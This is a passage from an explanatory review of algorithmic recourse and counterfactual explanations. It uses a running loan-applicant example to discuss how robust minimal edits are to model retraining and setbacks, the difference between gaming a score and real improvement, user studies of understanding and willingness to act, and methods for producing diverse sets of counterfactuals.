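Neither test shows whether people follow recommendations. The hospital patients changed over four hours because of illness and treatment, and nobody had advised them to do anything. Asemota and Hooker acknowledge that longitudinal data don't show which changes were intentional, and that people may behave differently once they receive advice. A bank could learn more by recording what it told each rejected applicant and comparing that with the figures on the person's next application, though it would miss everyone who never applied again.

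### Why the smallest edit is fragile

The smallest edit only just reaches the decision boundary, because going any farther would make it larger. The person can therefore miss the result they wanted if the boundary moves farther away or if they fall slightly short of the edit.

Suppose the bank retrains its model and the constant moves from −4 to −4.2. An applicant who stayed in her job four more years, as the bank advised, now scores −0.2, and the bank rejects her again. To qualify, she would need about five more months in the job, $4,000 more income or $2,000 less debt.

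A change in the constant affects every edit equally, but a change in one attribute's weight affects some edits more than others. The next table shows the new score after each of three edits that would have brought a person to exactly 0 under the old model.

| Change to the model | Income alone | Years alone | All three attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant falls from −4 to −4.2 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
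| Income counts 10 percent less | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.25 |
| Years count 10 percent less | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Debt counts 10 percent more | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

All of them would be rejected, but the person who changed all three attributes never falls more than 0.25 points short. Someone who changed only income could fall 0.4 points short, because their plan depended entirely on how the bank weighs income. Spreading an edit over several attributes limits the damage from a change in any one weight.

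Edits to yes-or-no attributes usually have a safety margin that the designer didn't have to add. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) considers a model that approves people when a single attribute, either 0 or 1, is above a threshold. The only possible edit is from 0 to 1, which usually goes well past the threshold. If the threshold later rises, everyone's edit still works until the threshold reaches 1, when all the edits fail.

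Before giving anyone advice, a lender with several years of records can measure how often retraining would undo it. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) describes a simple procedure in which the lender trains a model on older data and generates edits for the people that model rejects. The lender then trains a second model on newer data with the same settings and counts how many of the edited profiles the second model rejects.

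### When several models are equally good

The advice can also depend on the bank's arbitrary choice of model. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020) uses the term "predictive multiplicity" for problems in which several models perform almost equally well but disagree about individual people. The bank might have chosen any of these models, and it might later switch to another.

*On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) tests which edits still work after such a switch. It compares what it calls "sparse" and "data support" edits. Sparse edits here are those with the smallest distance, whether or not they change few attributes. Data-support edits must also lead to a profile that could plausibly occur in the data.

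They generated edits for one model using the Give Me Some Credit and FICO datasets, then tested them on other models with similar error rates, including models of a different type. The data-support method's edits stayed valid more often than those of the two nearest-edit methods on almost every model. The data-support method did slightly worse only on the FICO data, when edits generated for random forests were tested on linear models. This matches the benchmark by Brughmans and colleagues, in which copying a real neighbor's whole profile worked on a second model far more often than a sparse edit did.

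*Counterfactual Explanations and Model Multiplicity* (Leofante, Botoeva and Rajani, 2023) likewise reports that the edits existing methods produce for one neural network often fail on another.

One borrower in the study by Pawelczyk and colleagues had been 30 to 59 days late with three payments and more than 90 days late with four. The method of Ustun and colleagues suggested reducing the payments made 30 to 59 days late from three to two, but also increasing those made 60 to 89 days late from zero to two. The data-support method reduced all late payments to zero, which matches the records of reliable borrowers. A competing model is much more likely to approve such a record, but the borrower would have to wait for past delays to drop out of the data.

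Data-support edits are more reliable, but they require larger changes. The paper derives an upper limit on the increase. With a perfect statistical model of the data, a data-support edit is less than twice as large as the nearest edit. Real statistical models are imperfect, so the researchers expect the true difference to be larger. In their experiments, the data-support edits were larger on both datasets, whether measured by the total change or by the largest change to any attribute.

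### Setbacks and the price of a safety margin

Even if the model stays the same, the applicant's circumstances may change. In *On the robustness of sparse counterfactual explanations to adverse perturbations*, Virgolin and Fracaros (2023) distinguish setbacks to the attributes a person is trying to change from shifts in the attributes that are supposed to stay the same.

Any setback in the changed attributes provably undoes the smallest possible edit, provided it doesn't push the person back past the starting point. For instance, if the applicant's employer counts only 3.9 of her four extra years, she falls short. But she can always recover by doing more of the same.

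A shift in another attribute can be worse. If the applicant's debt grows by $1,000 while she builds up her years in the job, she ends up at −0.1 and has a new problem to solve. Some shifts are beyond anyone's control. In an example from Virgolin and Fracaros, the model takes inflation into account, and if a financial crisis pushes inflation up, the applicant may have no way to get the loan. An edit to one attribute relies on the others staying the same, so a designer who recommends one should check what happens if they change.

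Likely setbacks can also change which edit is best. In an example from the paper, a patient can reduce a heart risk by treating either a vitamin deficiency, at a cost of 3, or high blood pressure, at a cost of 4. Treating the deficiency is the smaller edit, but if a setback would add 2.5 to its cost and only 1 to the cost of treating blood pressure, the totals are 5.5 and 5, so treating blood pressure is the better choice.

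Virgolin and Fracaros tested these ideas on five datasets, with random forests and neural networks. They chose reasonable setbacks by hand, such as saving 10 percent less than planned or a two-year delay in a court case, then applied 100 random setbacks to each edit. They measured the effort an edit requires by combining its distance with the share of attributes it changed.

When the search ignored setbacks, recovering from them generally raised the total effort to between five and ten times that of the original edit, and to over 100 times in the worst case, on the income data. Edits chosen to withstand setbacks took between one and seven times as much effort as the smallest edit when nothing went wrong, but usually much less when something did. Protection against shifts in the unchanged attributes was less reliable, and often insufficient on the credit and income data.

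The ordinary search seldom found a robust edit by accident. In 27 percent of cases for random forests on the credit data, its edit roughly matched one protected against both kinds of change. On the income data, this never happened.

The protected edits also tended to change more attributes. In one case, the increase was up to 30 percent of all attributes, or about three. On the credit data, however, the protected edits were as sparse as the others. These results don't prove that sparse edits have to be fragile, because the search weighed robustness against sparsity, and the researchers note that a designer could give sparsity more weight.

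In the loan model, the applicant has to gain 2.2 points instead of 2 to still qualify if the constant falls to −4.2, which means 4.4 years in the job instead of four. A margin of half a point would require five years. The bank should tell her both how long is enough today and how long would allow for a reasonable change in the model, because she may prefer to take the risk and apply sooner.

### Changing the score without changing the outcome

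A bank's score is supposed to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. If a recommended change would improve the score without making the applicant more likely to repay, the recommendation is advice on gaming the score.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) illustrates this with a hospital that uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. The model relies partly on symptoms, so a visitor could get in by taking cough drops while remaining just as infectious. Getting vaccinated would lower the actual risk. The paper calls a change in the model's decision "acceptance" and a change in the real situation "improvement," and argues that recourse should aim for improvement first.

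A search for the smallest or easiest edit will often suggest treating a symptom, as cough drops do, because symptoms are usually easier to change than their causes. A better causal model of the attributes doesn't solve this problem. Karimi and colleagues' method accounts for how attributes affect each other, but it still selects changes by whether they alter the model's decision.

König and colleagues argue that advice that changes a model's prediction without a real improvement harms both the institution and the people who follow it. If the institution promises to honor the advice, it commits itself to decisions it knows are wrong. If it makes no promise, people may spend effort on a change that has no effect on a later model's prediction. The result of a real improvement is more likely to last, because any accurate model's predictions should reflect it.

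Their own method looks for the cheapest action a that satisfies

P(good outcome after a, given what is known about the person) ≥ γ,

where γ is a level of confidence that the person chooses. It considers only attributes that cause the outcome, so it would never recommend cough drops. The institution must also adjust its model so that it recognizes the improvement. In experiments on artificial and partly artificial data, the method led to both improvement and acceptance, given correct causal knowledge.

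*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when many people follow the advice and the lender then retrains its model on the results. In one example, people open dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit scores. Once enough people do this, having more accounts no longer predicts repayment well, so the retrained model gives it less weight and the people who followed the advice lose what they gained.

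The same could happen to the loan applicant. Perhaps the bank's model counts years in the job because steady people tend to keep their jobs and repay their loans. If applicants start staying in jobs only to qualify, time in a job becomes a weaker sign of repayment. Suppose the retrained model gives 0.4 points per year instead of 0.5. With six years in her job, the applicant would score 2 − 1 + 2.4 − 4 = −0.6, so her four years of waiting would not have been enough.

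Avasarala and colleagues look for a model that no longer changes when the lender retrains it on data from people who responded to it. Their procedure predicts how people will respond to the current model, retrains on the predicted data and repeats. They prove that this converges for a linear model as long as people don't respond too strongly. In tests on credit data, models that accounted for causes gave people less reason to manipulate attributes that don't affect repayment. The recommended actions tend to involve several attributes, because they assume the effort an action takes grows with the square of its size, as under L2.

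One objection to putting improvement first is that the lender could instead change the model so that it stops using attributes that are easy to manipulate. König and colleagues reply that such attributes can be very good predictors, as symptoms are of Covid, so dropping them would make the decisions less accurate.

Another objection is that improvement requires even more causal knowledge than ordinary recourse. The bank would have to know whether staying in a job makes people more likely to repay, as well as whether it raises their pay. Without that knowledge, it can't honestly present its advice as a way to become a better borrower.

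An applicant wants the loan, so it's also not obvious that she should care whether she improves by the bank's standards. Her interests partly overlap with the bank's, because a loan she can't repay would hurt her too. But König and colleagues accept that fooling a model isn't always wrong, and may be justified when the model's task is morally questionable.

An edit that would fool the model, like the two extra pets in Freiesleben's example, can still help someone understand or contest a decision. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) separates such uses from advice. An audit of a model can use any counterfactual, but advice should include only actions that improve both the prediction and the outcome.

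### How long the bank should stand by its advice

König and colleagues say that advice is useful for planning only if it stays valid indefinitely or comes with a clear expiration date. The simplest solution is for the bank to promise to approve anyone who reaches the stated figures by a certain date, even if it has retrained its model by then. The applicant would no longer need a safety margin against retraining, but would still need one against her own setbacks.

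Such a promise costs the bank less if the advice makes people more likely to repay, and if the plan is short. A bank might reasonably commit for two years but not four, which is another reason to offer the applicant the joint edit. If the bank won't make any promise, it should tell her that the figures are based on its current model and may change before she reaches them.

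## Check the edit against what people understand and would do

Even when an edit is valid, within a person's power and likely to last, the person may misread it, doubt it or decide that the loan isn't worth the trouble. Only tests with people can show whether small edits to few attributes help with any of this, and such tests are rare. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations. Only 21 percent included any test with users, and about 7 percent tested a specific property of the proposed method.

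The existing studies measure three outcomes: understanding, acceptance and willingness to act. People understand a model if they can predict what it would do in other cases. They accept an explanation if they find it a reasonable account of the decision, and they are willing to act if they would carry out the edit. These outcomes don't always go together. The loan applicant may understand that an income of $80,000 would have got her approved but have no intention of trying to double her pay.

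### Learning from the closest edit

Some of the best evidence for small edits comes from a game in which players feed a herd of aliens. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), players chose how many leaves of each of five plants to feed the herd, up to six per plant. The herd grew after a good choice and shrank after a bad one. After every second round, the game showed players what they could have chosen for a better result.

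One group of players saw the smallest edit to their own feeding choice that would have worked better. The other group's suggested feeding also had to occur in the model's training data, which is a common way to make edits plausible. The researchers expected the plausible edits to help more because they would give players a better picture of the data.

Instead, people who saw the closest edits had larger herds in the last two of the 12 rounds. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to compare their choice with a similar one, and that narrowly missing a better result may motivate them, but they didn't test either explanation. They call for larger studies to confirm the effect, because it was small overall and only 74 of the 100 participants gave answers that passed the quality checks.

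The players may also have learned to adjust their feeding without learning the rule behind the herd's growth. Growth depended on the amount of one plant, but only if the amount of either of two others was in the right range. When asked which plants mattered, both groups classified about three of the five correctly. Players who had seen the closest edits did better than chance at picking out the irrelevant plants, but not the relevant ones. The two groups rated the explanations about equally useful.

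Players could freely change the number of leaves and see the result in the next round, and they received feedback six times. A rejected loan applicant usually gets one letter, and trying out the edit might take her years. The study also compared edits by their distance, not by how many plants they changed, so it supports keeping edits close but doesn't show that they should change only one attribute.

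### Attributes with few possible values

Warren and colleagues ran an experiment in which every edit changed a single attribute. They used an app like the one in Keane and Smyth's example, which predicts whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. The 127 participants judged 40 cases and learned the app's answer after each one, then judged another 40 without feedback.

During the first phase, one group received counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. A second group received a cause ("because he drank 4 units"), and a third learned only the result. Over both phases, the counterfactual group judged 63.6 percent of cases correctly, the cause group 61.4 percent and the result-only group 59.0 percent. The single-attribute edits improved accuracy by 4.6 percentage points over the result alone, which was the only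 statistically significant difference between the groups.

The participants were also more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causes, and trusted the app more. But their ratings weren't significantly higher than those of people who received no explanation.

The kind of attribute made a larger difference. In the second phase, people were more accurate when they considered a drinker's sex, or whether the stomach was full or empty, than when they considered weight or drinking time. They had improved since the first phase only on sex and stomach fullness. The same pattern appeared in all three groups, so the explanations can't have caused it. One possible reason is the number of values each attribute could take, since drinking time had 60 in the materials and sex had two.

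The same researchers published a follow-up in 2023, with two experiments and more than 330 participants. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the follow-up, edits that changed only categories were easier to interpret than edits that changed both categories and numbers.

Sparsity hides this difference because it counts a switch from renting to owning a home the same as a raise. Someone trying to understand the model may learn more from the switch, but buying a home can be much harder than getting a raise, so the switch isn't necessarily better advice.

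### Ranges instead of exact targets

Most counterfactuals give one value for each attribute, so people have to guess what would happen at other values. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) compared these single values with ranges. They showed 252 people explanations of rejected loan applications. The underlying model used the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the length of the loan. An explanation with ranges guaranteed approval as long as every attribute stayed within its range.

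The participants answered 12 questions of three kinds, which asked them to choose the change most likely to get an application approved, predict the decision on a new application, and identify the attribute of an approved application where a small change would be most likely to lead to rejection. Participants given ranges answered 9.24 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.46 for those given exact targets. The format of the explanation (a table, a sentence or a set of number lines) made no clear difference to understanding.

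Part of this advantage is built into the test, because a person can often read the answer off a range. But exact targets do have a real problem. In their comments, 45 of the 125 people who received them assumed that an application close to the target would probably be approved. That assumption is especially risky with the nearest counterfactual, which leaves no room for falling short.

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a study of house prices. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues divided 236 people into four groups. One group received no explanation, one a score for each attribute's importance, one an exact counterfactual, and one a counterfactual with ranges. The counterfactuals showed how a house would have to differ for the model to value it at €50,000 less.

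In the first part, participants saw the model's prediction and estimated the true price. Only the group shown ranges did significantly better than the group with no explanation. But the three kinds of explanation didn't differ significantly from one another, so the study doesn't establish that ranges are better than exact targets. The second part tested more directly whether participants understood the model. They had to predict its output for new houses, and none of the explanations helped.

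People who had received ranges were also more likely to let the model make the estimate for them, as long as they could see all the details of the house. Röber and colleagues treat this as a sign of trust. People can rely on a model whose answers they can't predict, so this result doesn't show that they understood it.

Neither study varied the size of the edits or the number of attributes they changed. But offering a range affects the size, because a range with room for error has to extend past the nearest counterfactual. The bank could tell the loan applicant that she would qualify with at least 6.5 years in her job, an income of at least $40,000 and debt of no more than $12,500. She would have to wait 4.5 years instead of four, but she could borrow another $2,500 in the meantime and still be approved.

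People don't necessarily make minimal edits themselves. In 2023, Eoin Delaney and colleagues compared people's edits to misclassified images with those of algorithms that look for minimal changes. According to Röber and colleagues' summary, people made broader changes that produced more typical examples. Someone correcting a badly written 8 might redraw both loops, while a minimal search would stop as soon as the classifier's output changed. These results give us reason to doubt that people would find the smallest edit the most natural, though they don't prove that people learn more from larger edits.

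### Accepting an edit and acting on it

Designers often assume that people will accept a small edit as an explanation and be willing to carry it out. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested both assumptions with 362 people in Japan interested in a car loan. Participants imagined applying for a loan worth a third of their annual income and submitted real information about themselves. Two weeks later, they learned that an AI system had rejected them.

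Each participant received five suggested profiles, all taken from real people. One changed as few attributes as possible, one was as close as possible to the participant's own profile, and three were random. The suggestions changed between one and 14 of 16 attributes, which included education, position at work, working hours and use of LinkedIn. For each suggestion, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether it was a reasonable explanation for the rejection and whether they would carry it out. Removing the suggestions that participants said they could not follow left 1,738 ratings of each kind.

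Acceptance was unrelated to the number of changes or their total size. Willingness to act was highest for the smallest edits, fell as edits grew, and then leveled off. This suggests that trimming a short list of changes may make people more willing to act, but trimming a very long list slightly may not.

The participants' comments suggest why the two outcomes differed. One person was told only to work from home for two to four hours a day instead of zero to two. They wrote "Almost same" and gave the explanation the lowest rating. Another was told to make ten changes, including becoming president of the company, and fully accepted the explanation because "the career is too different." But people liked small suggestions as something to act on. Someone who could get the loan by working longer hours promised to do it "in a heartbeat."

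The results on acceptance have a serious problem, because none of the changes that participants saw would have got them the loan unless their income had also risen. The imaginary lender rejected every loan worth more than a quarter of the applicant's income, and all the participants failed for this reason. Tominaga and colleagues left income out of the profiles because every suggestion would otherwise have included a higher income, and they wanted single-attribute edits to a variety of attributes.

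The person who doubted that working from home could explain the rejection was therefore right. The study doesn't show that people would reject a small edit that does explain a decision, such as a higher income. It gives some reason to worry about large edits, because several participants accepted long lists of changes as proof of their own shortcomings, even though the lists omitted the only attribute that mattered. So a high acceptance rating is poor evidence that an explanation is correct.

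The results on willingness are easier to interpret, since people can judge how much they would mind a change even if it wouldn't work. But these results still don't show that the number of changes matters in itself. Longer lists usually also involved more change and were harder to carry out, and people who disliked them complained about the time and money as well as the number of items. People were also saying what they would do for an imaginary loan.

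### How hard each person finds each change

The same change can be easy for one person and hard for another. In a pilot study by Choudhury and colleagues, one participant ranked raising a credit score as the second easiest of five changes, and another ranked it as the hardest.

The pilot asked 20 people to choose between two edits in each of 20 loan applications. One edit was closer to the original by ordinary distance. The other was closer by a weighted distance, for which the researchers had estimated how hard each attribute was to change:

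weighted distance = Σ wₖ × |x′ₖ − xₖ| / rangeₖ

The weight wₖ is higher for attributes that are harder to change. People chose the edit with the smaller ordinary, unweighted distance about 64 percent of the time, so the weighted distance predicted their choices worse than the unweighted one. When one edit changed fewer attributes, people chose it about 69 percent of the time. Both figures come from pairs of edits that the researchers picked because the two distances ranked them in opposite order, so the figures don't show how well distance or sparsity would predict choices in general.

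In the main study, the researchers gave each person their own weights for how hard they found it to change each attribute. They interviewed 41 people twice, for about an hour each time. In the first interview, each participant chose between two edits 25 times. The researchers then estimated the weights from these choices using a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into scores.

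In the second interview, participants chose between an edit that was small by the ordinary distance and one that was small by a distance using their personal weights. On average, they chose the personally weighted edit 80.2 percent of the time. Of the 41 participants, 31 chose it in at least 70 percent of cases, and two usually preferred the other edit. This is fairly strong evidence that using the same distance for everyone can lead to the wrong edit. But many of the participants came from a university's mailing lists or the researchers' own contacts, and they were judging imaginary loan applications.

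### The point where a change becomes too much

Personal weights don't account for people picking an edit only because they have ruled out the other one, as participants in the pilot sometimes did. The researchers examined this in the second interview by gradually making a preferred edit more demanding. If someone had chosen to raise their monthly income from $5,000 to $5,500, the interviewer tried $6,000, then $6,500, and so on until the person switched to the other edit or rejected both.

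These limits differed from person to person. One participant ruled out a raise of more than 20 percent because it would require a new job. Another wouldn't consider a credit score above 780, which would take years of on-time payments. A bank could ask applicants for their limits.

Choudhury and colleagues combined the limits and the weights in a two-stage model. A person first discards every edit that goes beyond one of their limits, then chooses the remaining edit with the lowest weighted distance. The next table applies this to the loan applicant, scaling each attribute by its MAD instead of its range. Suppose she wants to leave her job soon, so one MAD of extra time there counts as 3 units of effort. One MAD of income counts as 1, and one MAD of debt counts as 0.5 because she has some savings. She considers a raise of more than $15,000 unrealistic.

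| Edit | Ordinary L1 distance | Personal effort | Within her limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income +$40,000 | 4 | 4 | No |
| Years +4 | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| Income +$10,000, debt −$5,000, years +2 | 3 | 4.5 | Yes |

Waiting four years is the best edit by ordinary distance, and doubling her income is the best by her own weights. But she would discard doubling her income at the first stage. The joint edit takes less effort than waiting four years, so the model predicts that she would choose it.

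Weights alone still favor putting the whole change on one attribute, as in any L1 search, but limits on each attribute can spread it across several. Repaying debt gains her the most points per unit of effort, but clearing all $10,000 gains only one point. A raise of $15,000 adds another 0.75, and half a year in her job supplies the rest. Changing all three attributes takes 3.25 units of effort, less than any edit in the table. A rule that allowed only one change would leave her with the four-year wait, which takes nearly twice as much effort.

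The evidence for the two-stage model is thin so far. It correctly predicted 27 of the 32 choices in which a participant found both edits acceptable. With so few choices, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 68 to 93 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The choices also came from the same interviews that led the researchers to propose the model, so it still needs a test on new people.

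Interviewees also chose between round and unrounded numbers, such as a monthly income of $5,500 or $5,257.29. They chose the round number 51 percent of the time, and explained their choices by how easy or beneficial the change would be. A bank that rounds a target up to add a small safety margin is therefore unlikely to deter many people.

### How many changes people want to read about

When people judge explanations without having to act on them, they don't always prefer the shortest. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, asked people to choose between explanations that mentioned three or six attributes. In the first study, 216 people considered targeted advertisements and rejected loan applications, and preferred six attributes in both cases. In the second, 960 people considered approved or rejected applications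 for a mortgage or a loan to buy a laptop. They again preferred six, but had no clear preference when the bank had refused the laptop loan.

These explanations included both counterfactuals and ranked lists of reasons, and the researchers estimated one preference for length across the two. An extra item in either gives people more information, but in a counterfactual it may also give them more to do. The participants were also choosing on behalf of a fictional person. The results show that six attributes aren't too many to read, but not that people want to make six changes. Warren and colleagues mention another study in which people seemed to prefer counterfactuals with three or four changes.

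The ratings that Liedeker and colleagues collected barely correlated with sparsity or proximity overall, so they also give little support to a fixed limit. The pattern within each dataset is harder to interpret than it looks. In the mushroom dataset, measures including sparsity and proximity had negative correlations with several ratings, between −0.38 and −0.64, and the researchers concluded that people preferred fewer and smaller changes there.

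That conclusion depends on how the researchers coded the ratings. Participants answered each question on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no," so a lower number meant a better rating. Unless the researchers reversed the scores first, a negative correlation would mean that explanations with more changes got better ratings. The paper doesn't mention reversing them, and its table of average ratings seems to use the original scale. If the correlations use it too, people preferred larger edits for mushrooms, and their apparent preference for more complete explanations of obesity was actually for less complete ones.

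The coding doesn't affect the main result, since a correlation near zero stays near zero when the scale is reversed. It also doesn't affect the finding that the datasets differed. The researchers also tried to predict the ratings from every combination of their seven measures. For satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best combination explained about a third of the variation. Most of the models did worse than guessing the average rating, and adding more than three or four measures usually made the predictions worse. A designer therefore can't replace user testing with several automatic measures.

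### Separate the number of changes from their size and effort

Adding a change to an edit usually makes the edit larger and harder to carry out. When people prefer an edit with fewer changes, they may be choosing it because it is easier. To find out, a researcher has to compare edits that differ in only one of these respects. The table gives some suitable examples from the loan model. All of its edits bring the applicant to exactly 0, and the last column uses her personal weights.

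| Edit | Attributes changed | L1 size | Personal effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years +4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Income +$40,000 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Income +$20,000, years +2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Debt −$10,000, years +2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Income +$10,000, debt −$5,000, years +2 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |

The two edits that change two attributes are the same size, so if the applicant prefers repaying her debt to getting the $20,000 raise, the reason must be the effort involved.

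The joint edit is also the same size as these two, but it changes two attributes instead of one. For someone who finds it exactly as hard to change income by one MAD as to change debt by one MAD, all three edits would take equal effort. If that person consistently preferred the edits with two changes, the number of changes would matter to them apart from effort.

**Size.** Waiting four years and doubling her income each change one attribute, but doubling her income is twice as large an edit, measured in MADs. For someone who finds a MAD of time in the job twice as hard as a MAD of income, the two edits take equal effort and differ only in size.

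The researcher therefore has to measure effort before choosing the pairs for each person, ideally in a separate session. The questions should ask people to compare one change with another, such as repaying $5,000 with staying another two years. If people compared whole combinations, the effort scores would include any dislike of long lists. The questions should also cover changes of different sizes, because a $40,000 raise may be far more than four times as hard to get as a $10,000 raise.

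Perfectly matched pairs won't exist for everyone. The researcher can instead show each person many pairs in which number, size and effort vary as independently as possible, as Ramon and colleagues did with the length, format and level of detail of their explanations. A statistical model can then estimate the influence of each:

log-odds of choosing A over B = a(N_B − N_A) + b(S_B − S_A) + c(E_B − E_A)

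Here N is the number of changes, S the size of the edit and E the effort it takes. If c is large and a is close to zero, people avoid edits with many changes only because they take more effort, and a designer should limit effort instead of the number of attributes. If a remains clearly positive, people dislike extra changes even when these add no effort, which would be a good reason to prefer sparse edits.

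This design measures which edit people would rather carry out. Testing understanding requires separate groups, because what people learn from one kind of explanation carries over to the next. One group would see edits with one change, another would see edits of similar size with several changes, and a third would see no explanation. All three would then predict the model's decisions on new cases, with no explanation on the screen. Some of these cases should depend on a combination of attributes, like the bank's "both" rule, because single-attribute edits are most likely to mislead people there.

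The edits should also be valid and include the attributes that decided the case, which would avoid the problem with the car loan study. Researchers should ask separately whether people accept the explanations. Including a few false ones would show whether people accept those just as readily.

When a study compares different edits, everything else about the explanations should stay the same. Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden (2022), in *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations*, found that 113 of 135 people preferred a newer method to the nearest-edit method of Wachter and colleagues. But the newer method gave five suggestions and the older one gave one, everyone saw the newer method first, and the older method often changed only the person's age. Any of these differences could have produced the preference.

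Researchers need enough explanations as well as enough participants. By the usual calculation, detecting a correlation of 0.3 between an edit's size and its average rating takes about 85 explanations, roughly three times as many as Liedeker and colleagues had for each dataset.

None of these studies followed people who had to carry out an edit in their own lives. A lender could ask rejected applicants which edit they plan to make, how hard they expect it to be and how long it will take, then contact them again after that time. The follow-up should include people who never reapply, because they may have found the edit too hard.

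## Choose between one edit, several alternatives and a plan

A search can usually produce many valid edits, so the bank has to decide how many to show the applicant and in what form. The table compares four options.

| Form | What she learns | What she can't tell from it | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One single-attribute edit, such as six years in her job | One difference that would have been enough | Whether other edits would work, and what else counted against her | She wants a short account of the decision, or can make that one change |
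| Several single-attribute alternatives, such as six years in her job or an income of $80,000 | Which attributes could each reverse the decision | Whether smaller changes would work together | She wants to know what the model relies on, or the bank doesn't know which change she would find easiest |
| One joint edit, such as an income of $50,000, a debt of $5,000 and four years in her job | A combination that would be enough | How much each part contributes, and whether she could skip one | No single change is within her power |
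| An ordered plan of small steps | Where to start and what to do next | Whether another route would be easier | The changes take a long time or affect one another |

*Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues, 2023) argues for showing more than one edit. Criteria such as sparsity and closeness conflict, so a designer who offers a single edit has decided how to weigh them, usually without knowing what the person needs.

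### How programs build a varied set

If a program returned the five nearest counterfactuals, they could be almost identical, such as staying in the job for 4, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 or 4.4 more years. DiCE avoids this by choosing the whole set at once and rewarding variety. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, define the variety of a set as

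diversity = det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + distance between counterfactuals i and j).

K is a grid with one entry for each pair of counterfactuals, and det(K) is its determinant, a number calculated from all the entries. For two counterfactuals, det(K) equals 1 − 1 / (1 + distance)², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as the distance between them grows. For numeric attributes, DiCE's distance is the average difference per attribute, measured in MADs. The next table pairs "stay four more years" with different second options.

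| Second option | Distance | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Stay 4.6 more years | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Stay 10 more years | 1 | 0.75 |
| Earn $80,000 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Earn $200,000 | 6 | 0.98 |

Near duplicates get a low score, as they should. But staying four years and staying ten are much the same advice, and this pair scores fairly high. The measure also favors an income of $200,000 over one of $80,000, which only makes the option harder. To discourage such extremes, DiCE minimizes

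average penalty for missing the desired output + λ₁ × average distance from the original − λ₂ × diversity,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much closeness and variety count.

Researchers still use this measure. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) turns it into a penalty of 1 − det(K). In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026), a method with strict rules about which combinations are realistic produced sets about as varied as DiCE's on most datasets. It fell furthest behind DiCE on a dataset where the rules allowed few different answers.

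For linear models, *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) instead finds alternatives by ruling out earlier answers. The program finds the nearest counterfactual, forbids changing the same numbers again, and repeats the search. For a category, it forbids only the new value, so after suggesting that someone own a home, it could still suggest renting. When a new rule leaves no valid edit, the program drops that rule. It stops when it finds the same edit twice in a row.

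With L1 distance, the program would first suggest that the loan applicant stay four more years. It would then forbid changes to years and might suggest an income of $80,000. If it forbade changes to income too, changing her debt alone wouldn't be enough, so it would drop that rule, find the income edit again and stop. She would get two alternatives, neither of which she could carry out within two years. The program would miss the option of staying two years and repaying her debt, because it had already ruled out changes to years.

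Building in her limits from the start avoids this problem but leaves less variety to find. Every combination that works within two years requires at least six more months in her job and at least $2,500 of repayment, so no two options can be completely different. Russell notes that people also benefit from knowing when no other explanation exists.

### Whether several explanations improve understanding

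Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE's sets of counterfactuals on a simple program that stood in for a human reader. The program classified each new case like the most similar example it had been given, and it predicted the model's decisions on nearby cases about as accurately as LIME. People may not learn this way, however.

Tompkins, Singh and Miller tested the assumption with people in *The Effect of Diversity in Counterfactual Machine Learning Explanations*. They recruited 251 people online and kept the 208 who gave sensible written answers. Participants studied eight credit applicants from the FICO data and saw each applicant's 23 attributes and the model's decision. Each group saw a different number of counterfactuals per applicant (zero, one, two, four or eight), generated with Russell's method.

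Diversity here meant the share of changed attributes that only one counterfactual in the set changed. Sets above 80 percent counted as high-diversity and those at or below 67 percent as low-diversity. Participants then predicted the model's decision for eight new applicants and picked the attributes most likely to change it. They scored higher on the second task if they picked attributes with large weights in the model.

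| Counterfactuals | Diversity | People | Correct predictions out of 8 | Attribute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 39 | 5.64 | 2.39 |
| 1 | – | 25 | 5.60 | 3.74 |
| 2 | High | 30 | 6.00 | 3.61 |
| 2 | Low | 27 | 6.30 | 4.21 |
| 4 | High | 21 | 5.62 | 3.36 |
| 4 | Low | 22 | 5.64 | 2.81 |
| 8 | High | 24 | 5.46 | 2.37 |
| 8 | Low | 20 | 5.55 | 2.34 |

Diversity had no significant effect on either task or on how much people said they trusted the model. The number of counterfactuals didn't significantly affect predictions, but it did affect the attribute scores. People who saw two did better than those who saw four or eight, and those who saw eight did no better than those who saw none. According to the paper's summary, seeing two was also better than seeing one, but that difference (3.89 against 3.74) was not significant.

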